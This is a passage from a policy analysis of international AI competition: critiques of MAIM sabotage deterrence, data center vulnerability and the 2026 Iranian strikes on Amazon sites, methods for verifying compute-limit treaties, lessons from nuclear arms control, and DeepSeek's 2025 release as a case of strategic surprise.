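Arnold's main objection is that governments would often misread what they saw. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack for no good reason. They might also miss a new algorithm that made a smaller site sufficient. Progress could come too fast for agencies to confirm, and the laboratories could be too scattered for them to watch. Spying could also make things worse, because a government with enough access to monitor a rival's research could steal it.

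Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all of this would be dangerous without MAIM too. In any race to superintelligence, governments that can't see what a rival is doing may panic and attack early, and MAIM at least encourages them to communicate and accept inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a government could recognize an intelligence recursion in time. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave a government little chance to respond.

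MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage, as unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The analogy is limited, since a country notices when its power grid fails but may not notice when a foreign laboratory automates its research.

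Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a country that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose safer methods. They partly concede the point, since their reply relies on slowing the rival down rather than persuading it to stop. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that governments will race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because they consider certain defeat worse.

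In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame and that retaliation would be less reliable than in a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM depends on preventing a project from succeeding, so nobody has to retaliate or identify the attacker. That answers the objection about deterrence, but a victim that guesses wrong could still retaliate against an innocent country.

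Even if MAIM works now, it may not work for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary because better chips and algorithms keep reducing what a dangerous project needs. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM should only give governments some years to set up something more stable. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware AGI needs, MAIM may not give them even that long.

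Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed relying less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's lead. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack because of an ambiguous photograph. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and reassurance.

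### How well the sites are protected

Gladstone AI's 2025 report, which argued that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading American laboratories, also examined data centers. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a possible attack, costing as little as $20,000, that could shut down a $2 billion site for six months to a year. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the report, had visited a large American company's data center with former special forces soldiers. Officials and data center operators told them about one attack in which someone stole intellectual property and a failed attack that would have shut down a whole site for months.

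Repairs could be slow because China makes many of the parts, and some already have waiting lists of several years. The Harrises expect China would delay deliveries further if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. They sensibly removed the details of the $20,000 attack from the public version of the report, but this means outsiders can't check the figure. OpenAI said the claims about its security appeared to be outdated.

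Spies can also rent space in the same building as their target. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) explains that many companies share "colocation" data centers, which provide about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Chinese and American companies may have racks inches apart, and a technician who makes frequent visits could plant a listening device or swap a component. In January 2025 the US government restricted where companies could store model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and required safeguards such as separate servers. Shah and Feldman consider that rule effectively dead. The danger is probably greater for models that run in rented space abroad than for training at a campus like Colossus 2, where outsiders have less reason to be near the racks.

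### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, during a war with the United States, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon data center in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, a data center standards group, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Water used to put out fires caused some of the damage.

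Six months later, Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. In July it also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but that strike is unconfirmed.

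The Guard has also threatened a site built for frontier AI. On April 3 it released a video about Stargate UAE, OpenAI's $30 billion campus then under construction in Abu Dhabi. According to The Next Web (2026), the video cuts from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage, with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, takes the threat seriously because the Guard had already attacked other data centers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects data centers that serve armed forces to become plausible targets, and compares them to the airfields and missile silos on each side's Cold War target lists.

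The March attacks support part of the case for MAIM by showing that drones can disable a data center for months. But Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. An AI developer that stored a copy of its model elsewhere would likewise still have the model after an attack, but it would lose the chips it needed to train the next one.

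The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It has an obvious reason to protect them from drones, but a rival that believed in MAIM might see the digging as preparation to build superintelligence.

### Chinese campaigns against American construction

A rival can also try to stop a data center from being built. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that in August 2026 the social media company X said it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts trying to turn Americans against data centers. The accounts posted about electricity prices and strain on the grid, and shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. They made up only about one in a thousand of the 200,000 accounts that X had linked to influence operations. Elon Musk, who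 owns X, has a large financial interest in data centers.

In June, OpenAI reported disrupting two networks linked to China that used ChatGPT to produce fake content, some of it about AI's energy use. Neither campaign caught on. The same month, a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on foreign propaganda against data centers. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, about as much as Colossus 2 has cost.

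The 200 foreign accounts probably caused very little of that opposition. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Politicians from both parties have supported moratoriums, and residents have filled council meetings to oppose local projects. In November, 40 ballot measures went against data centers.

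## Monitoring a treaty that limits AI training

Rival governments could agree to monitor each other's data centers instead of threatening them. For example, the United States and China could each promise to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP before it began. That threshold is a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs above it would be illegal unless the country had declared them and let the other side monitor them, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

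*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a limit on AI training as a test case but doesn't choose a number for it. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with lists of each country's chips, and ask to visit a site when something didn't match.

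The rule would give each government warning of what the other was training without stopping either from training. Daley thinks both might want that if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected lasting dominance from being first would have little reason to warn others, and no monitoring system could change that.

### Declared runs and undeclared ones

Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared training run matched its owner's description and that nobody had done a large run without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides undeclared runs into those done in the spare time of a known data center, at a hidden data center, or on many small groups of chips working together. The first would be a case of hidden purpose, which satellites do little to detect, and the second would be a case of hidden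 existence.

Known data centers are a bigger problem than they may seem. At 40% of its peak rate, Colossus 2 could do 10^26 FLOP in about a day. A smaller site with 100,000 H100e would need about two weeks, and over a year it could do 25 times that amount:

100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The owner would therefore have to account for at least 96% of the site's computing each year, because the other 4% would be enough for an undeclared run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, three and a half hours of missing records would be enough to hide one.

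### What a government can learn without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Five are national technical means, which a state can use alone: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Three need permission for inspectors to visit data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, need rules about hardware.

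Each of the five methods has an obvious countermeasure. A state can hide the building and its power use, buy through shell companies, use older or locally made chips, and keep the staff small. Whistleblowers may not be able to reach a foreign agency. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews to get around this, but the suspected country would have to allow them.

An agency could use a site's electricity records to estimate how much computing it had done, but only if it also knew which chips were there. If the computers drew their full rated power, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 30 gigawatt-hours at Colossus 2's efficiency and 74 at Horinger's. The agency still wouldn't know whether the site had done one big training run or answered many questions.

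In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investment in computing and power. They don't expect even spies and hackers to provide reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. But these methods do make it risky to leave a large site off a declaration.

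### Inspectors and measuring devices

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to them.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Each side must trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Record the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
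| Sensors, such as power meters | Estimate a site's total computing and compare it with the declared jobs | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent stories | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

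Baker and colleagues say a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. That seems too strong for the last three layers, whose effectiveness they call unclear. Each of the first three might eventually be able to verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

The sensor layer depends on a procedure called compute accounting. During a declared run, the operator regularly saves the state of the model and publishes a short string of characters calculated from the saved file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, but any later change would produce a different string. Inspectors then choose a few stretches of the run at random, and the operator sends the saved files and training data for those stretches to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard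 together. Computers there check the files against the strings and repeat the training for each stretch. If the result matches the next saved state, that stretch was genuine, and neither country has had to show its model to the other.

Random checks can be quite efficient. If 4% of the stretches in a site's records were false, rerunning 75 of them would very probably expose at least one:

1 − 0.96^75 ≈ 95%

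The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same logic when it inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency measures enough randomly chosen containers to have a 90 to 95% chance of noticing a diversion of the most sensitive material, according to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

After checking the declared jobs, inspectors subtract the computing those jobs used from the site's total, which they estimate from the sensors. The remainder must be too small for a violation. An operator could still cheat by claiming that a declared job ran less efficiently than it did and using the extra time for a secret one, so inspectors need to know how fast the declared job should run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool the rerun.

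*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a simpler option, restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let chips exchange data freely within groups of 128 but allow very little data to pass between each group and the rest of the building. The groups could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently share the terabytes of data that a large training run requires. The inspectors would need access to the building but not to anybody's code.

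Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most other monitoring methods need years of research. They think engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that attaches to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. They say countries could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

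### A register of chips

Devices at declared sites cannot rule out undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. Only a few factories make the chips, and a tracked chip stays on the register even if its owner moves it to a warehouse.

Cameras and inspectors could check that registered chips stay in place. Trusted servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 km of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but if somebody extracted the key, a different machine could answer while the real chip was on another continent.

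*How to Catch a GPU* points out that a complete register would make hidden sites much easier to find. If every new chip went to a monitored site, agencies would have to search for unregistered chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would be hard, because analysts couldn't name the owners of 4.5 million H100e at the last count, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 to China by the end of 2025. Each year without a register adds to the chips that agencies would have to find. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so negotiators would have to include them or accept a gap.

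### How the threshold decides what can be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100e. At 40% of its peak eight-bit rate, such a site does about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 126,000 seconds, or 1.5 days

Each further tenfold increase in the threshold makes the run ten times longer. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, four of which limit training compute. The strictest limit is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The others are in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and a proposal for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The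 table's last column assumes, for illustration, that foreign agencies have a 50% chance of discovering the smaller site each year.

| Limit (FLOP) | Who would ban training above it | Time with 10,000 H100e | Time with 100,000 H100e | Chance of discovery during the smaller site's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft | 1.5 days | 3.5 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 15 days | 1.5 days | 3% |
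| 10^26 | None of the four | 146 days | 15 days | 24% |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 4 years | 146 days | 94% |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, agencies would have years to find the smaller site, and its owner would have little reason to start a four-year training run, since better chips and methods would overtake it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, agencies would have to find the site while the state was still building it. Construction gives them extra time, but several of the covert nuclear plants described earlier stayed secret for two years or more.

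A high limit would exempt too many models. At 10^27 FLOP, for example, xAI wouldn't have had to declare Grok 4. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without another training run. A treaty could limit measured capability instead, but inspectors would then have to find and test every model, including secret ones.

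Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, whatever it is used for. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban them above 10^20. Counting eight-bit operations, these limits come to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has 29 times the computing power allowed by the higher limit. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, without knowing what the chips had been used for. But *Keep the Future Human* and the pause-button proposal include none of the methods for finding hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten looked for. This matters more for the pause-button proposal, because a hidden site could exceed that proposal's limit in about two weeks.

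### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is much stricter than Daley's rule. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, although people could keep using existing models. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Member states would also restrict research on better AI algorithms. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council.

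Because nobody could count on finding a hidden site within a day and a half, the draft tries to leave no chips for one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits that one country can demand when it suspects another. The chips would then go into monitored facilities, with inspectors on site. Nobody else could keep more than 16 H100e together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP:

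10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 79 million seconds, or 2.5 years

It could pass the 10^22 level, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in nine days.

Scher and colleagues believe the draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and that adopting the draft would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. Their confidence that the draft is technically sufficient depends largely on the initial search for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden capacity is the part of any such treaty most likely to fail as the limit falls.

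### The nuclear record

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments, not technical ones, about how much doubt a government could accept, and the Soviet Union also had to consider what visiting Americans might see. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

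Later verification systems worked better. Baker (2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system for each. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few countries have tried to cheat under these systems.

A global network of about 300 sensors for detecting nuclear explosions has the clearest record, having detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The best American and Soviet arms treaties combined satellites with inspections, and Baker finds one serious accusation of secret cheating under them. Twenty-six years after one of the treaties took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a missile it banned. It isn't clear how long the violation had gone unnoticed.

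The strongest IAEA system, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in a country. It is the closest equivalent to a search for hidden data centers, but it has hardly been tested against secret nuclear plants. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under the protocol. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Other governments had told them about some of these sites. Iran struggled to explain the particles, and its limited cooperation left the details unclear.

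The older IAEA system had a much worse record. It concentrated on the nuclear plants that countries declared, and in about 50 years no state is known to have tried to divert a significant amount of material from one. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspectors missed. Iraq worked on its weapons program in buildings next to ones the inspectors were visiting, which they discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

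Baker gives several reasons for this gap. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most countries couldn't make nuclear fuel entirely on their own, and that governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere. They also knew of no good way for the IAEA to find hidden plants. Iraq's program came close enough to a bomb to change their minds, and the Additional Protocol followed later in the 1990s. Each country had to accept it separately, so closing the gap took many years.

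An AI treaty that only put sensors in declared data centers would repeat the mistake. It would also lack an advantage the IAEA has, since uranium and plutonium give off radiation and chips don't. Even with that advantage, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and it works slowly. In 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger system for undeclared activity. By comparison, a hidden site could do 10^26 FLOP in less than half a year.

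Baker does find some grounds for optimism. Nearly every country has told inspectors where its nuclear plants are, so getting countries to disclose where their data centers are shouldn't be impossible. The strongest monitoring systems each replaced a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete system that governments can easily strengthen after a scare.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

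Daley argues that better monitoring can make a treaty less likely, because the evidence that a country is complying often contains its secrets too. If a laboratory reports its chip use to the secretariat every week, the reports show whether it has stayed within the limit, but also when its experiments start and how often its machines break down. Combined with satellite images and hiring records, they might reveal when its next model is due.

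Better software lets the other country learn more from the same data, including data it stored years before, so the laboratory's government wants to share less. Sharing less leaves more doubt about whether that government is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the laboratory's government more worried about spying. Daley calls this a feedback loop and thinks rapid progress in AI will speed it up.

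The history of arms control supports only part of this argument. In 1963 the instruments were too weak to identify every underground test reliably. If they had been able to, the two sides would have had much less to argue about. In 1972, according to Baker, the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, but it accepted limits on its missiles that the Americans could check by satellite. The satellites also photographed many other things, but they would have done so without a treaty. Better satellites made agreement easier because nobody had to grant them access. None of Daley's historical examples shows better instruments ruining a deal.

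The treaty banning all nuclear tests is better evidence for Daley's more modest claim that technology can't settle how much verification is enough. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the treaty's monitoring system, and the system works. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and eight hadn't when Baker wrote.

Daley's argument is most convincing inside data centers, where inspectors need permission. The same chips there may serve a company's customers, its researchers and the military, so better analysis could make a government less willing to let inspectors in. That depends on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other information, which Daley calls filterability. Harack and colleagues propose to do this with a neutral data center, where each government would learn only whether a run had followed the rules.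 If this worked, better technology would make a treaty easier to accept. Daley says researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a determined state.

How much a country loses by being inspected also depends on how much the other side already knows. If the Harrises are right that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading American laboratories, China would learn little from inspections, while American inspectors in China might learn a great deal, so China would have more reason to refuse.

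To slow the loop, Daley wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they commit to negotiating positions. They would measure what each method detects, what sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Speed is essential because, as Daley argues, discovering a training run after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

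### Where the talks stand

None of the current talks has produced a plan for verifying limits on training. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council announcements of a dialogue on AI. The two are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the State Council uses "AI". The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next meeting is due in November. The quoted passages don't mention declaring training runs, counting chips or visiting data centers.

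The channel's purpose is also vague. Before the summit, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government could keep a secret training run out of such a channel by not mentioning it.

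Harack and colleagues say states can already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits. They say states can't yet verify a joint system for detecting and responding to emergencies in each other's computing, and might still be unable to after five years of work.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans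 in charge of military AI*, 2026). The military agreement would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited after five years of effort, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

Britain has a broader proposal. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to reach a deal that year (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The deal, called the Manchester Compact, would ask countries to ensure that people can intervene in AI systems, to report incidents and to have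 outsiders check that models are safe, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

The independent checks are the closest any of these talks has come to verification. Other governments could learn something from them about a model submitted by its developer for testing, but a safety test can't show whether the same country is training another model elsewhere. The checks might not establish much about the submitted model either. Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

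## DeepSeek in January 2025 as a case of surprise

Most methods of monitoring AI development are most effective on large sites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best of its day, built on a training run that used chips drawing only about 3 MW. The model wasn't close to AGI, but a week later Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in history, even though most of what alarmed investors had been public for weeks or years.

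### What DeepSeek had already made public

DeepSeek's existence and purpose were never secret. Liang Wenfeng started it in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he co-founded that uses AI to trade. That month, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article in the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, reported that High-Flyer planned to train large language models and already had a billion-yuan supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies had that many in mid-2022, all of them major technology companies.

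In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model and charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut their prices in response. Liang told an interviewer that July that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was not money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translated the interview, introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". By December 31, ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) had already summarized the translation for English readers.

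DeepSeek's engineers had by then published a detailed description of the supercomputer. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, gave the number of servers, the network layout and the power each server used, so anyone could work out the total:

1,250 servers × 2.5 kW ≈ 3.1 MW

This leaves out storage and cooling, but an intelligence agency would be pleased to know as much about a secret site.

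### The releases and the reaction

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, and R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. Anyone could download either model.

On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, erasing $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%. Investors worried that developers might need far fewer chips than expected. heise's *Deepseek-R1* reported that competitors held crisis meetings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment", and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them.

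Specialists were much less surprised. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been discussing DeepSeek for months while the American public ignored it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had praised its researchers after V2. Nusca (2025) noted in *DeepSeek* that *Fortune* had covered the company the week before the crash. The Chinese government had noticed too. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, reported that Liang had attended a symposium the previous week at which Premier Li Qiang asked for advice on a government report.

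### The $5.6 million training run

The number that drew the most attention came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek had published a month before the crash. Its engineers trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. They used 2.788 million chip-hours in total and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

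2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

DeepSeek said this figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Many people still compared it with other companies' much broader budgets. For example, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models.

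The chip-hours themselves are believable. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its numbers for each piece of text. It has 671 billion numbers but uses 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By the usual rule of six operations per active number per token, the main training took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

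To finish in the stated time, the chips had to run at only about 17% of their peak eight-bit rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different calculation and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It concluded that V3 followed the known relationships between a model's size, its data and its training cost.

Colossus 1 used about 1.39 kW per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, V3's chips would have needed 2.8 MW, or about 4 MW with cooling. Satellite detection seems to become unreliable below about 10 MW, so a satellite search might never have found the computers that trained V3.

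Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. The January version of the R1 paper gave no costs, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had used. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two runs on 512 H800s, lasting 198 and 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is about 5% of V3's chip-hours and would cost about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If these figures are right, DeepSeek had little to hide about R1's final training, though the figures don't cover all the experiments that led to it.

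### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, spread over several locations and shared with High-Flyer. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the widely quoted $5.6 million. About 10,000 of the chips were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. If the rest were H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, the total was equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100e.

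A leak in July 2026 suggested a much smaller number. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, described the minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it would have had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes, and Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips. But he was explaining to investors why the company needed more computing power, so he had little reason to overstate the number.

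| Computers | Chips | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---|
| R1's final training | 512 H800s | 0.7 MW |
| V3's final training | 2,048 H800s | 3 MW |
| High-Flyer's supercomputer | 10,000 A100s | 3 MW |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate, January 2025 | 50,000 of the H100's generation | Up to 70 MW, in several places |

How DeepSeek got its chips is also in dispute. High-Flyer bought the A100s before the United States restricted them, and Nvidia has said it also delivered the H800s before they were restricted, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The H100s are harder to explain, because US rules had barred them from China since 2022. American officials suspected DeepSeek of having some without authorization. If SemiAnalysis was right that it had 10,000, the suspicion was justified, but that figure is an estimate.

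### Three explanations for the surprise

Outsiders may have underestimated DeepSeek's compute. But the supercomputer it had described in August 2024 was enough to train V3, at least in raw arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers measured 2.2 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per second on each A100. If a real run achieved 40% of that, it would have taken about six weeks:

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 2.2 × 10^14 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 3.75 million seconds, or 43 days

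The older chips had less memory and slower connections, so the run would probably have taken longer. Still, outsiders didn't need to know about a hidden stock of chips to see that DeepSeek could train such a model. Extra chips would have mattered more for the research before the run. If outsiders did miss any, counting chips would have helped more than looking for buildings. Even if all 50,000 had been at one site, it would have been below 100 MW, where Epoch AI starts to have trouble finding data centers.

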